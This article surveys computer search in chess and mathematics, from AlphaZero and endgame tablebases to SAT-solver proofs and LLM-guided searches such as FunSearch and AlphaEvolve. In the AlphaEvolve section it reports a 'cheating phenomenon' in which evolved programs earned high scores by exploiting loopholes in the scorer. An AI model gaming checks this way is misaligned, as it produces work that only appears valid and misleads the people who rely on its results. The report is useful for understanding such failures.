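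This approach had never worked well in Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that this was because nobody had managed to write successful rules for judging a position. Programs had to learn to judge positions instead. In 2017 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, took a method it had developed for Go and applied it to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The program, AlphaZero, started with only the rules of each game.

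AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how these outputs guide a *Monte Carlo tree search*. Each round of the search starts at the current position and follows moves that the network rates as probable, that have done well so far, or that have rarely been tried. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the average estimated result for each move that led there. After many rounds, the program normally plays the move it has tried most often.

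The network learns from games that the program plays against itself. Training reduces (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty on large network weights. Here z is the result of the game, v is the network's prediction of that result, p is the set of probabilities the network assigns to the moves before the search, and π is the share of the search's visits that each move received. The first term improves the network's predictions of results. The second brings p closer to π, so the next search starts from better move probabilities.

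AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish searched 70 million. Silver and colleagues called this selective approach "arguably" more human-like and traced it to Shannon.

The match conditions were open to objection because Stockfish had to spend exactly a minute on every move and had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions. In a fuller test in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six. chess24 reported that AlphaZero also won when Stockfish had a library of openings. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, but lost with a thirtieth.

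Counting positions understates how much computation AlphaZero used, because running a large network takes far more arithmetic than adding up piece values. Much of the computation also took place before the match, in training, which used 5,000 specialised processors just to generate games. Kasparov (2018), in *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, called the program the embodiment of "work smarter, not harder", but also observed that within hours it had played more games than people had ever recorded.

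Stockfish provides a cleaner comparison, because its developers changed the evaluation and kept alpha–beta search. In August 2020 they added a small neural network (announced in Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*), which they had trained to predict the scores that a moderate-depth search gave to millions of positions. A single move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update much of the calculation instead of starting again.

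The network roughly halved the number of positions Stockfish could search each second, but the new version was at least 80 Elo points stronger, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Its better evaluation of positions more than made up for the lost speed. On the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, an 80-point lead means an expected score of about 61%. Version 14, released in 2021, was at least 400 points stronger than a version from 2016, according to Stockfish's developers, which corresponds to an expected score of 91%. In 2024 the developers removed the handwritten evaluation altogether.

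People have long been unable to compete seriously with the best chess engines. Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, put those engines at about 3600 Elo, while the highest rating any person had reached by then was 2882. The two figures come from separate pools of players, so the exact gap is uncertain. Friedel also reported one expert's estimate that a world champion with unlimited thinking time could hope for one draw in ten games.

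### Chess without search

A network that learns to predict what a search would find might be able to play without searching. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, using a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. They collected positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move. From these 15 billion scores, the network learned to estimate the probability of winning after any move. To play, it scores every legal move once and picks the one with the highest score.

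The largest network had 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data, so the network had not just memorised the answers. It also solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, though fewer than 2% of their starting positions were in the training data.

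| Player | Positions examined per move |
| --- | --- |
| Searchless network, 2024 | about 30 |
| A master in de Groot's experiment | 44 |
| AlphaZero in 2017, one minute | 4.8 million |
| Stockfish in 2017, one minute | 4.2 billion |
| Deep Blue in 1997, three minutes | 36 billion |

By this measure the network is even more selective than the master. But producing its training data took Stockfish the equivalent of 24 years on a single processor. The network is quick because Stockfish had already done the searching. The researchers describe the network as an approximation of Stockfish's algorithm.

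The approximation is also imperfect. Against other programs, the network's rating was only 2299, while Stockfish with 1.5 seconds per position reached 2940. The network's rating against people was higher, at 2895, perhaps partly because people tend to resign hopeless games and programs don't. Programs may also be better at exploiting the network's occasional tactical mistakes. The network also had trouble converting winning positions. When several moves all looked certain to win, it could switch between plans without making progress, so Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to choose among the moves in such positions.

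In their tests, a modest search also added over 400 points to each program's rating. AlphaZero rose from 1992 with its value network alone to 2470 with 400 rounds of search per move. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design, rose from 2418 to 2858. These gains are large, but the starting ratings were already far above those of most human players.

Some positions are easier to evaluate with a network than by long calculation. In a *fortress*, the weaker side sets up a defence that the stronger side can never break. However far ahead a program looks, the stronger side still has its extra pieces, so material counts still suggest a win. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a Leela network finding the only move that reaches a fortress and correctly evaluating the position as a draw. Such networks may still do something like searching internally,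 and researchers have found signs of look-ahead in one of them.

### Solved games and endgame tablebases

None of these programs plays perfectly, and nobody has proved what the result of a perfect game of chess would be. A game is *weakly solved* if people know the result of best play from the starting position and have a strategy that guarantees it. It is *strongly solved* if they know the result from every legal position.

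Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers in 2007, after 18 years of intermittent computing. They built a table of the correct results for all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forwards from the start until the lines of play reached the table. This proved that perfect play leads to a draw. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, but a weak solution needs only a small part of them, because it can ignore positions that arise only if the winning or drawing side departs from the strategy. In *Othello is Solved* (2023), Hiroki Takizawa announced that perfect play also leads to a draw in Othello, which has about 10^28 positions. Shannon put the number of chess positions at about 10^43, and Kasparov expects that no technology now conceivable will solve chess.

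Chess endings are a different matter. An *endgame tablebase* lists the correct result for every position with a given set of pieces, usually with the number of moves to checkmate. A program builds it backwards. For king and rook against king, the steps are:

1. List every legal arrangement of the three pieces, with each side to move, and mark the checkmates.
2. Mark every position in which White can move straight to a checkmate as a win in one move.
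3. Find the positions in which all of Black's moves lead to positions already marked as wins for White, and mark them as losses for Black.
4. Go back another move to find White's wins in two, and repeat until a pass adds nothing new.

Every position still unresolved at the end is a draw. If a capture leaves fewer pieces, the program looks up the result in a smaller table it has already built. This is pure brute force. With king and rook against king, White never needs more than 16 moves to force checkmate.

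By 2018 there were complete tables for all endings with up to seven pieces, covering about 424 trillion positions. The tables showed that human experts had made mistakes even in small endings. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, had the grandmaster Walter Browne play a queen against a rook, an ending the queen's side can always win with correct play from the starting position he was given. A computer defended using a table. Browne failed to win within the 50 moves allowed by the rules. The computer often moved the rook away from its king, which masters had considered a mistake. Browne studied the ending, tried again two weeks later, and won in exactly 50 moves.

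Browne could learn that ending, but no one has managed to explain the longest wins. One position with seven pieces takes 549 moves to win against the best defence. A player normally explains a long plan by dividing it into stages, such as driving the king to the edge and then winning a pawn. In these endings the pieces move around for hundreds of moves with no capture and no visible progress, and then the defence collapses. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé compared following an earlier record win of over 200 moves to being told the meaning of life without understanding a word of it. The table shows that each move brings checkmate one move nearer, but it contains no intermediate goals.

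Some games have a simple rule that makes such a table unnecessary. Shannon's example is Nim, in which players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. A player can tell who is winning by writing the pile sizes in binary, one above the other, and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against best play. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 give 011, 100 and 101. The middle column contains a single one, so the player to move can win, by taking two matches from the pile of three. A program could fill in a table for Nim backwards, as for chess, and every entry would agree with the rule, but the rule itself would not appear in the table. Shannon doubted that chess has such a rule, because its own rules are so arbitrary and complicated. The chess table would be the same whether the 549-move win has no short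 explanation or has one that nobody has found.

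## What has search without machine learning settled in combinatorics and logic?

A program can build an endgame tablebase because a chess ending has a finite number of positions. Mathematical questions usually concern infinitely many objects, such as all maps or all whole numbers, which no computer can check one at a time. Before a search can settle such a question, someone has to show that checking a finite number of cases is enough.

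The first famous case was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest one. Largely by hand, they compiled a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. A computer then spent more than 1,000 hours working through colourings to check that, for every arrangement on the list, a four-colouring of a smaller map can always be turned into one of the whole map. The smallest map needing five colours therefore cannot exist, so four colours are always enough.

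### The two-colour Schur problem

In 1917 Issai Schur proved that if each positive whole number is given one of finitely many colours, some colour must contain two numbers and their sum. The two numbers may be equal, as in 1 + 1 = 2. The *Schur number* S(k) is the largest n for which the numbers from 1 to n can be coloured with k colours without this happening.

With two colours, the answer takes a few lines:

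1. Colour 1 red. Then 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2.
2. Then 4 must be red, because 2 + 2 = 4.
3. Then 3 must be blue, because 1 + 3 = 4.
4. The numbers 1 to 4 are now split into {1, 4} and {2, 3}, and neither part contains a sum of its own members.
5. The number 5 can't be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, and it can't be blue, because 2 + 3 = 5.

So S(2) = 4. Any colouring of a longer list would include a colouring of 1 to 5, so this small check settles the two-colour question for all the whole numbers. The method can only prove that no good colouring of all the whole numbers exists. If one did exist, a computer could colour longer and longer lists for ever without proving it. Schur's theorem guarantees that the search ends for any number of colours, but not how soon. With five colours and 161 numbers there are 5^161 colourings, or about 10^112.

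### Inside a SAT solver

Programs handle questions of this size by translating them into formulas of true/false variables for a SAT solver. A great many problems can be written this way, and the survey *Computer-assisted graph theory* (2025) attributes the solvers' effectiveness to the research this has prompted.

For the numbers 1 to 5, let x1 be true if 1 is red and false if 1 is blue, and so on up to x5. Each sum then gives two conditions, called *clauses*. The symbol ¬ means "not".

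| Sum | Not all red | Not all blue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 + 1 = 2 | ¬x1 or ¬x2 | x1 or x2 |
| 1 + 2 = 3 | ¬x1 or ¬x2 or ¬x3 | x1 or x2 or x3 |
| 1 + 3 = 4 | ¬x1 or ¬x3 or ¬x4 | x1 or x3 or x4 |
| 2 + 2 = 4 | ¬x2 or ¬x4 | x2 or x4 |
| 1 + 4 = 5 | ¬x1 or ¬x4 or ¬x5 | x1 or x4 or x5 |
| 2 + 3 = 5 | ¬x2 or ¬x3 or ¬x5 | x2 or x3 or x5 |

A good colouring exists exactly when some choice of values makes all twelve clauses true. The solver guesses a value, say x1 true, then looks for clauses that have only one way left to be true and sets the values they force. This is *unit propagation*, and here it follows the same steps as the argument made by hand. The first row forces x2 to be false, so x4 must be true, and then x3 and x5 must both be false. That makes the clause "x2 or x3 or x5" false, which is called a conflict.

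The solver now traces the conflict back to the only guess that caused it, x1, and permanently adds the clause ¬x1 to the formula. With x1 false, the same chain runs again with the colours exchanged and ends in another conflict. This time there is no guess to take back, so no good colouring exists.

This method is called *conflict-driven clause learning*, and it matters more in larger problems. Suppose the solver had coloured ten irrelevant numbers before it guessed x1. A plain backtracking search could run into the same conflict under each of the 1,024 colourings of those numbers. The learned clause doesn't include them, so it rules out all 1,024 cases at once.

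The second half of the small search was unnecessary, because exchanging red and blue turns any good colouring into another one. *Symmetry breaking* adds clauses that stop the solver from repeating work in this way. Here, declaring that 1 is red is enough. With five colours, the solver would otherwise repeat its work for all 120 orderings of the colours. *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) gives the first colour to 1 and the second to 2. Two colours can't cover 1 to 5, so it gives the third colour to at least one of 3, 4 and 5.

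Some newer programs look for symmetry during the search. *Computer-assisted graph theory* describes a framework in which a solver builds a graph piece by piece. As it does so, a second program checks for partial graphs that are only relabelled versions of others and changes the formula to exclude them.

### Cube-and-conquer

Clause learning works best when a short contradiction is available, but a very hard formula may have none until the solver has fixed many variables. *Cube-and-conquer* therefore splits the problem first. A look-ahead program tries setting a variable to true and then to false, and measures how much each choice simplifies the formula. It branches on a variable for which both choices simplify the formula a lot, and repeats this until the pieces look easy. Each piece is defined by a list of assigned values, called a *cube*. A clause-learning solver then works on the formula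 with those values fixed.

The pieces are independent, so thousands of processors can work on them without communicating. For the five-colour Schur problem, Heule's program produced 10,330,615 cubes, and 2,400 copies of the solver finished them in less than three days. Splitting can also save time on a single processor. On one Schur subproblem, total time was lowest with about 10,000 pieces. With only a few pieces, some seemed as hard as the original subproblem, and with very many, splitting took most of the time.

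People designed the splitting rules, and a good rule can make a hopeless search feasible. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) estimated that their problem would take 300,000 hours of processor time with the standard rule. Adjusting the rule's constants by hand reduced this to 35,000. For the Schur problem, the estimate with the usual rules was many decades of processor time. Heule found that these rules gave too much weight to the clauses about sums, which far outnumber the clauses requiring every number to have a colour. A new weighting reduced the total to about 14 years.

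These are guided searches that remain exhaustive, so a bad rule wastes time but can't lose a solution.

### Checking a negative answer

Anyone can quickly check a colouring that a solver finds, but a solver's report that none exists could be the result of a bug. Modern solvers therefore record the clauses they learn, usually in a format called DRAT, and a separate program checks the record.

For the numbers 1 to 5, the record has two lines, ¬x1 and the *empty clause*, which stands for a contradiction. The checker confirms the first line by assuming x1 and propagating until it reaches a conflict. It confirms the second by propagating from ¬x1, again without guessing. DRAT also allows clauses that don't follow from the formula, as long as adding them can't turn a solvable formula into an unsolvable one. Such clauses allow a proof to include symmetry breaking.

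When a problem has been split into pieces, the certificate must also show that the pieces cover every case. Heule's certificate for the Schur problem had three parts, which justified the symmetry breaking, refuted each piece, and proved that the pieces covered every case. It filled more than two petabytes (two million gigabytes). Converting it to a format that a formally verified checker could read, and then checking it, took 36 years of processor time, over twice as long as finding the answer.

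Like Lean, the checker doesn't test whether the formula represents the original question. In the Schur case, a person can read the dozen lines of ordinary code that generated the formula. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) repeated the Pythagorean triples computation and verified all one million cases with a certified checker. That took 2,608 days of processor time, and the result still depends on the encoding being correct.

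### Four results in combinatorics and one about Turing machines

| Problem | Posed | Answer | Processor time | Size of proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boolean Pythagorean triples | by the 1990s | 7,825 | 4 years | almost 200 terabytes |
| Schur number five | 1917 | 160 | 14 years | over 2 petabytes |
| Keller's conjecture, dimension seven | 1930 | true | 43 hours (smallest version) | 224 gigabytes (largest version) |
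| Empty hexagon number | 1970s | 30 | 2 years | 180 terabytes |
| Fifth busy beaver number | 1962 | 47,176,870 | 10 hours (final check only) | 38,000 lines of code |

A problem's age is a poor guide to how much computing time it needs. Keller's conjecture was open for almost 90 years, but the final computation took less than two days of processor time because mathematicians had already done most of the reduction.

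The Pythagorean triples problem needed the least reduction. Ronald Graham had offered $100 for an answer to whether the whole numbers can be divided into two parts so that neither part contains a, b and c with a² + b² = c². Unlike in Schur's case, no theorem guaranteed that a search would end. The search showed that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided in this way but those from 1 to 7,825 can't, so the answer to Graham's question is no.

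The last step is like the argument for the number 5 above. Every good colouring of 1 to 7,824 gives 5,180 and 5,865 one colour, and 625 and 7,800 the other. But 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², so 7,825 can have neither colour. Heule and colleagues had no short reason why those four numbers must be coloured this way, and left open whether there is a proof that people could read.

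### Keller's conjecture

In 1930 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that whenever equal cubes fill a space of any dimension without gaps or overlaps, two of them share a complete face. Oskar Perron proved the conjecture for up to six dimensions in 1940. Counterexamples in ten dimensions (1992) and eight (2002) showed that it is false in every dimension from eight up, so only dimension seven remained open.

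The cubes can sit at any position, so there are infinitely many arrangements to rule out, and mathematicians took three decades to make the problem finite. In 1986 Sándor Szabó showed that only repeating arrangements matter, and he and Keresztély Corrádi then turned the question into one about graphs. By 2017, work by Andrzej Kisielewicz and Magdalena Łysakowska had reduced dimension seven to a single graph. Each of its 279,936 points is a list of seven digits from 0 to 5. Two points are joined if their lists differ in at least two places, and by exactly 3 in at least one of those places. The conjecture is true in seven dimensions if and only if the graph has no set of 128 points that are all joined to one another.

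Brakensiek, Heule and colleagues (2019), in *The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture*, encoded this question with 39,424 variables. Without symmetry breaking, the problem was too hard for the best solvers, and with a general-purpose symmetry program it would have taken a few years of processor time. They adapted Perron's arguments from 1940 to show that any such set of 128 points could be rearranged so that three of its points had mostly known digits. Programs then sorted the remaining possibilities into 21,525 cases. One case was much harder than the rest, so they split it into 33 smaller ones. The solver finished all the cases in 43 hours and found no such set.

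The step based on Perron's work relies on the conjecture being true in six dimensions, which could not be expressed in the formula. This step was the only part of the symmetry breaking that was not checked by machine. Brakensiek and colleagues also ruled out sets of 128 points in two larger graphs, so that the result would not depend on the 2017 reduction.

### The empty hexagon

In the early 1930s Esther Klein noticed that any five points in the plane, with no three in a line, include four that form a convex quadrilateral (one with no dents). Paul Erdős later asked whether every large enough set of such points contains an *empty* convex polygon with a given number of sides, with none of the other points inside. Joseph Horton showed that the answer is no for seven sides by constructing arbitrarily large sets with no empty heptagon. Tobias Gerken and Carlos Nicolás independently proved that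 every large enough set contains an empty hexagon, and Gerken's proof showed that 1,717 points are enough. Mark Overmars had already used a computer search, which improved a set of points little by little, to find 29 points with no empty hexagon.

In *Happy Ending*, Heule and Scheucher (2024) proved that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with no other points inside it. The points' coordinates can take infinitely many values, but whether such a hexagon exists depends only on which side of the line through any two points each other point lies. Their logical formula therefore has one basic variable for each of the 4,060 groups of three points. The variable is true if the rightmost point of the three lies above the line through the other two.

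Their first encoding, with standard splitting, would have taken about 1,000 years of processor time. It identified an empty hexagon by checking all 20 triangles that its corners form. While studying the solver's behaviour, the researchers noticed that it sometimes discarded some of these checks as redundant, and they worked out why. Suppose a convex hexagon has corners a, b, c, d, e and f, and the triangle ace is empty. If the corner triangle abc contains points, replacing b with the one closest to the line ac makes the new corner triangle empty and keeps the hexagon convex. Doing the same at d and f produces an empty hexagon, so checking one triangle is enough.

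This is an insight as mathematicians use the word. As with the domino swap on the mutilated chessboard, people found it by looking at what a solver had done. The solver could find the redundancy in easy instances but had difficulty when the triangles were wide, so Heule and Scheucher built it into the formula.

They also split the problem by hand into 312,418 pieces, and total processor time fell to about two years. On one sample piece the improved encoding was about six times as fast, so most of the 500-fold saving presumably came from the splitting. The splitting method also mattered on a related but easier problem, which the researchers expected to take about 1,000 hours without splitting and 10,000 hours with an existing splitting program. With their own splitting rule, it took 231 hours.

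The solver's certificate did not cover the step from points in the plane to the formula. *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number* (2024) proved that step in Lean.

### The fifth busy beaver number

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a small table of instructions. A machine with five states and two symbols has a table of ten entries. Some machines stop when started on a blank tape, and others run forever. In 1962 Tibor Radó asked for the largest number of steps that any machine of a given size takes before it stops. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. To prove that this is the record, someone had to show that every other five-state machine either stops within that many steps or never stops.

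There are about 16.7 trillion such machines, so the list is finite, but a machine that is still running might stop later. Alan Turing proved that no single method can decide this for all machines. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, report how an online collaboration decided it for all the five-state ones. They first cut the list to 181,385,789 machines by filling in an entry of the table only when the machine first needed it, and by leaving out machines that differ only in the names of their states. They then applied a series of tests, from simple to specialised:

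| Method | Machines settled |
| --- | --- |
| Running the machine until it stops or provably repeats itself | 175,373,810 |
| Describing the tape by the short patterns that can occur on it | 6,005,142 |
| Describing the tape by repeated blocks | 6,577 |
| Running the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
| Certificates found in advance and then verified | 40 |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 |
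| Individual proofs | 13 |

The first test settled 96.7% of the machines. Most of the other tests show that a machine never stops by finding a set of situations (tape contents, position and state) that includes the starting situation, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never stops. The set can include situations that never arise, which often makes it much easier to describe than the machine's actual behaviour.

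People had to work out what each of the last 13 machines was doing. One of them, Skelet #1, settles into a repeating pattern, but only after about 5 × 10^51 steps, far more than any computer could run one by one. Another, Skelet #17, keeps a list of whole numbers and would stop only if the list reached a certain form. Xu (2024), in *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number*, proved by conventional means that this never happens.

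Most of the contributors had no academic position. In 2024 one of them, known only as mxdys, combined two years of the group's work with new methods in a single proof for Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Coq itself generates the machines and runs the tests, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. The computation in the Coq proof of the four-colour theorem also runs inside Coq. The group also found a second new value, 3,932,964 steps for machines with two states and four symbols.

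Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. More computing power helped prove him wrong, but no amount of it could have resolved Skelet #1 by direct simulation.

### Deriving equations from equations

SAT solvers decide questions about a finite number of variables. Other provers start with equations that hold for all values of their variables and search for consequences. The search space is infinite, because the prover can always derive another equation.

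A small example comes from *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025). Let ◊ be any operation that combines two elements into one, and suppose that x = y ◊ ((z ◊ w) ◊ (y ◊ x)) for all x, y, z and w. The task is to prove that x = y ◊ (z ◊ (y ◊ x)). The only difference is that the given equation has the product z ◊ w where the goal has z. The right-hand side of the given equation is a product, so every element x is a product. Therefore z ◊ w can be any element, and the goal follows.

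A prover called Vampire found this proof without such an overview. It assumed that the goal was false, matched one side of the given equation with part of a second copy, and substituted. The result contradicted the assumption. In harder problems, each new equation can combine with all the earlier ones, so the list grows very quickly. Provers simplify equations as they go and usually discard any that exceed a certain length. This keeps the search manageable, but if the limit is too low, the prover can discard an equation that the proof needs.

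The first famous success of this method was proving the Robbins conjecture. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins proposed that all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not", follow from three equations. Two are the rules that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter. The third is n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x, where + stands for "or" and n for "not". It is easy to check that this equation is true in Boolean algebra, but hard to show that only Boolean algebras satisfy all three. Neither Robbins nor Alfred Tarski, one of the leading logicians of the 20th century, could do it.

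William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory designed a prover called EQP and chose its settings. It found a proof in October 1996 after running for about eight days. Steve Winker had already shown that Boolean algebra would follow from the existence of certain special elements, such as a pair c and d with c + d = c, so EQP only had to prove that such elements exist. The proof was a chain of equations short enough for people to check line by line, unlike the SAT certificates.

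### Twenty-two million implications

The Equational Theories Project used both kinds of search, for proofs and for counterexamples, on a much larger scale. Terence Tao launched it in September 2024, and more than 50 people took part. They took all 4,694 essentially different equations that use an operation ◊ up to four times and asked, for each ordered pair, whether the first equation implies the second. By 14 April 2025 they had answered all 22,028,942 questions, with proofs in Lean.

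To show that one equation does not imply another, it is enough to find an operation that satisfies the first but not the second. For example, x ◊ y = y ◊ x does not imply x ◊ (y ◊ z) = (x ◊ y) ◊ z. Let the elements be 0 and 1, and let x ◊ y be 0 if x and y are both 1, and 1 otherwise. The order doesn't matter, but (0 ◊ 0) ◊ 1 is 0 while 0 ◊ (0 ◊ 1) is 1. A single operation can refute a great many implications, because it is a counterexample to every implication from an equation it satisfies to one it doesn't.

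The participants checked all roughly 4.3 billion operations on two, three or four elements, which took 165 hours of processor time. They refuted 13,632,566 implications using just 524 of these operations.

| Outcome | Share of all implications |
| --- | --- |
| False, refuted by an operation on at most four elements | 61.9% |
| True | 37.1% |
| False, but needing another kind of counterexample | 1.0% |

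Pure brute force therefore refuted about 98% of the false implications. Automated methods also proved almost all of the true ones, which number more than eight million. Only 10,657 needed a direct proof, because the rest follow from these by chaining implications or by swapping the operation's two inputs throughout. Bolan and colleagues report that automated provers found a complete set of these direct proofs very quickly.

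That left about 223,000 false implications. Checking every operation on five elements was not feasible, since there are about 3 × 10^17 of them. Random sampling produced little, because a random operation satisfies few equations. People had to suggest families of operations that were more likely to work. One productive family was x ◊ y = ax + by, with whole numbers that wrap around after some prime p, as the hours do on a clock. For instance, x ◊ y = x + 7y with p = 11 shows that the equation x = y ◊ (((x ◊ y) ◊ x) ◊ y) does not imply x = x ◊ x. There are about 10^126 operations on eleven elements, but only 121 of them have this form, so a computer can try them all instantly.

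Other false implications have no finite counterexample, so a search through finite operations could never refute them. For example, one equation in the list implies another on every finite set but not on infinite ones. This is because a function from a finite set to itself that never gives the same output twice must produce every element, while such a function on an infinite set may miss some. The participants formalised a counterexample on the integers, with x ◊ y equal to 2x minus half of y, rounded down.

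Methods like these settled most of the remaining implications, often with a program doing the routine work. Perhaps two dozen needed constructions of their own, and the hardest took several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean. For some of these, a person would repeatedly propose an extra condition for the counterexample to satisfy, and a prover would test whether the condition made the counterexample impossible.

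Provers also depended on people to set them up well. One proof in a side project took several hours to find with a very broad search, but 0.2 seconds once somebody had chosen better settings. More than once, a misplaced "for all" in the question led a prover to a false proof that equation 677 implies equation 255 for operations on finite sets. The participants had already answered all 22 million questions for operations in general, and by December 2025 they had answered them for finite sets too, except for this one and its mirror image. They suspect that a finite counterexample exists, but nearly all their techniques provably fail to produce one or have turned up nothing.

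## What changes when a trained model guides the search?

People designed the splitting rules that made the Schur computation feasible and suggested the families of operations that refuted most of the last false implications in the Equational Theories Project. Since about 2023, language models have been used for more of this work. A model proposes a program, a proof step or a whole argument, and a scoring program or Lean tests it. Such a search can explore spaces far too large to enumerate, but it isn't exhaustive.

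### Evolving programs

The first well-known result of this kind concerned *cap sets*. In this problem, a point is a list of n digits, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. Three points form a line if, in every position, their digits are all the same or all different. A cap set is a set of points that contains no line. The 81 cards in the game Set correspond to the points with four digits, and the largest cap set has 20 cards. With eight digits, there are 6,561 points and about 10^1975 sets of points. Before 2023, the largest known eight-digit cap set had 496 points.

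A search can look for a short program that produces a large cap set instead of the set itself. Suppose a fixed program goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. Only the priority rule can change, and changing one line of it can change the whole set. The rule "take points without a 2 first" gives a cap set of 2^n points, because three points made only of 0s and 1s can't have three different digits in any position. This is the largest possible set for two digits (four points), but for eight digits the rule gives only 256.

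Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, automated the search for better rules. Their system, FunSearch, works as follows:

1. People write the fixed program, a simple first rule and a scorer that checks the result and counts the points.
2. A language model receives some of the best rules so far and writes a new one.
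3. The scorer runs the new rule and rejects it if the program fails or the set contains a line.
4. The system stores the rule with its score, and the cycle repeats.

FunSearch is an evolutionary search in which a language model supplies the mutations and a scorer does the selection. It found a new cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, which anyone could check. It did not show that 512 is the maximum, and it depended on people choosing a good fixed program.

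FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, also came from Google DeepMind. It uses stronger language models and needs far fewer proposals from them:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What evolves | One function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Proposals from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to score a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
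| Benefit from a larger language model | None | Yes |

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and a colleague (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. They mostly used its "search mode", which evolves programs that search for constructions. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far. A single slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast conventional search through millions of candidates. Early in a run, programs that explore widely tend to score best, and later ones make small, specialised adjustments. AlphaEvolve also has a "generalizer mode", which looks for one program that works for every size of the problem.

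In most cases AlphaEvolve found the best known construction again, and in several it found a better one. Some of the improvements were small, such as the one for *Kakeya sets*. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, in a space where the coordinates are whole numbers that wrap around after a prime p. In three dimensions, the smallest known sets had p³/4 + 7p²/8 points, plus an error of at most a constant times p. For roughly half of the primes, AlphaEvolve found a set with p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points, so the two main terms stayed the same. Two other Google systems handled the proof: Deep Think proved the formula, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four and five dimensions, the researchers had to check Deep Think's proofs by hand.

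The four-dimensional set was almost the same as one in a published paper. AlphaEvolve did not have access to the paper, though its language model may have been trained on it. Georgiev and colleagues thought that someone could have found the set through conventional experiments, but only with a lot of time.

AlphaEvolve also missed some known results. One test concerned *Nikodym sets* in a plane of q² points, where q is a perfect square. Every point of the plane must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set, and the aim is to make the set small. The best known sets leave out about q^(3/2) points. At first, AlphaEvolve found only sets that left out roughly q log q points, which is far fewer when q is large. The researchers then added to the prompt that a set of the known size was possible, without explaining how to build it. AlphaEvolve immediately did much better and eventually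 matched the record. This resembles what Barreto and Price found when they made Erdős problems sound easier. Relying on such hints is a limitation for open problems, where nobody can honestly supply them.

In three dimensions and above, AlphaEvolve's Nikodym sets were complicated and not the best possible, but Tao used them as a starting point for a simpler and better construction. Experts also helped AlphaEvolve, which usually did much better when a specialist in the problem wrote the prompt.

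The scorer matters as much as the language model. If a problem requires a function to be positive everywhere but the scorer tests it only at certain points, a program can get a high score with a function that dips below zero between them. Georgiev and colleagues saw several such exploits and called them a "cheating phenomenon". Some runs also exploited mistakes by a cheap language model in the scorer. An evolutionary search is good at finding these loopholes because it keeps programs that score well, regardless of why they do.

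An accurate scorer can still be unhelpful. In one problem, the aim was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. A count of touching pairs doesn't improve when two cylinders move closer without touching, so the search went faster with a score based on the distances between cylinders. AlphaEvolve works best on problems where a candidate can improve gradually. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that it excels at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had found time to look for, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

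### Searching over proof steps

An unfinished proof has no obvious score, so AlphaProof learned to estimate one. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system adapts AlphaZero's method to Lean. The positions are *proof states*, which list the facts available and the goals still to prove, and the moves are *tactics*, lines of Lean that change the state.

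To prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", for example, one tactic assumes "P and Q", a second splits the goal into Q and P, and the remaining tactics prove each part from the assumption. The prover must finish both parts after a split, whereas a chess player needs only one good move. AlphaProof therefore works first on whichever unsolved part looks hardest, since the whole proof fails if that part does.

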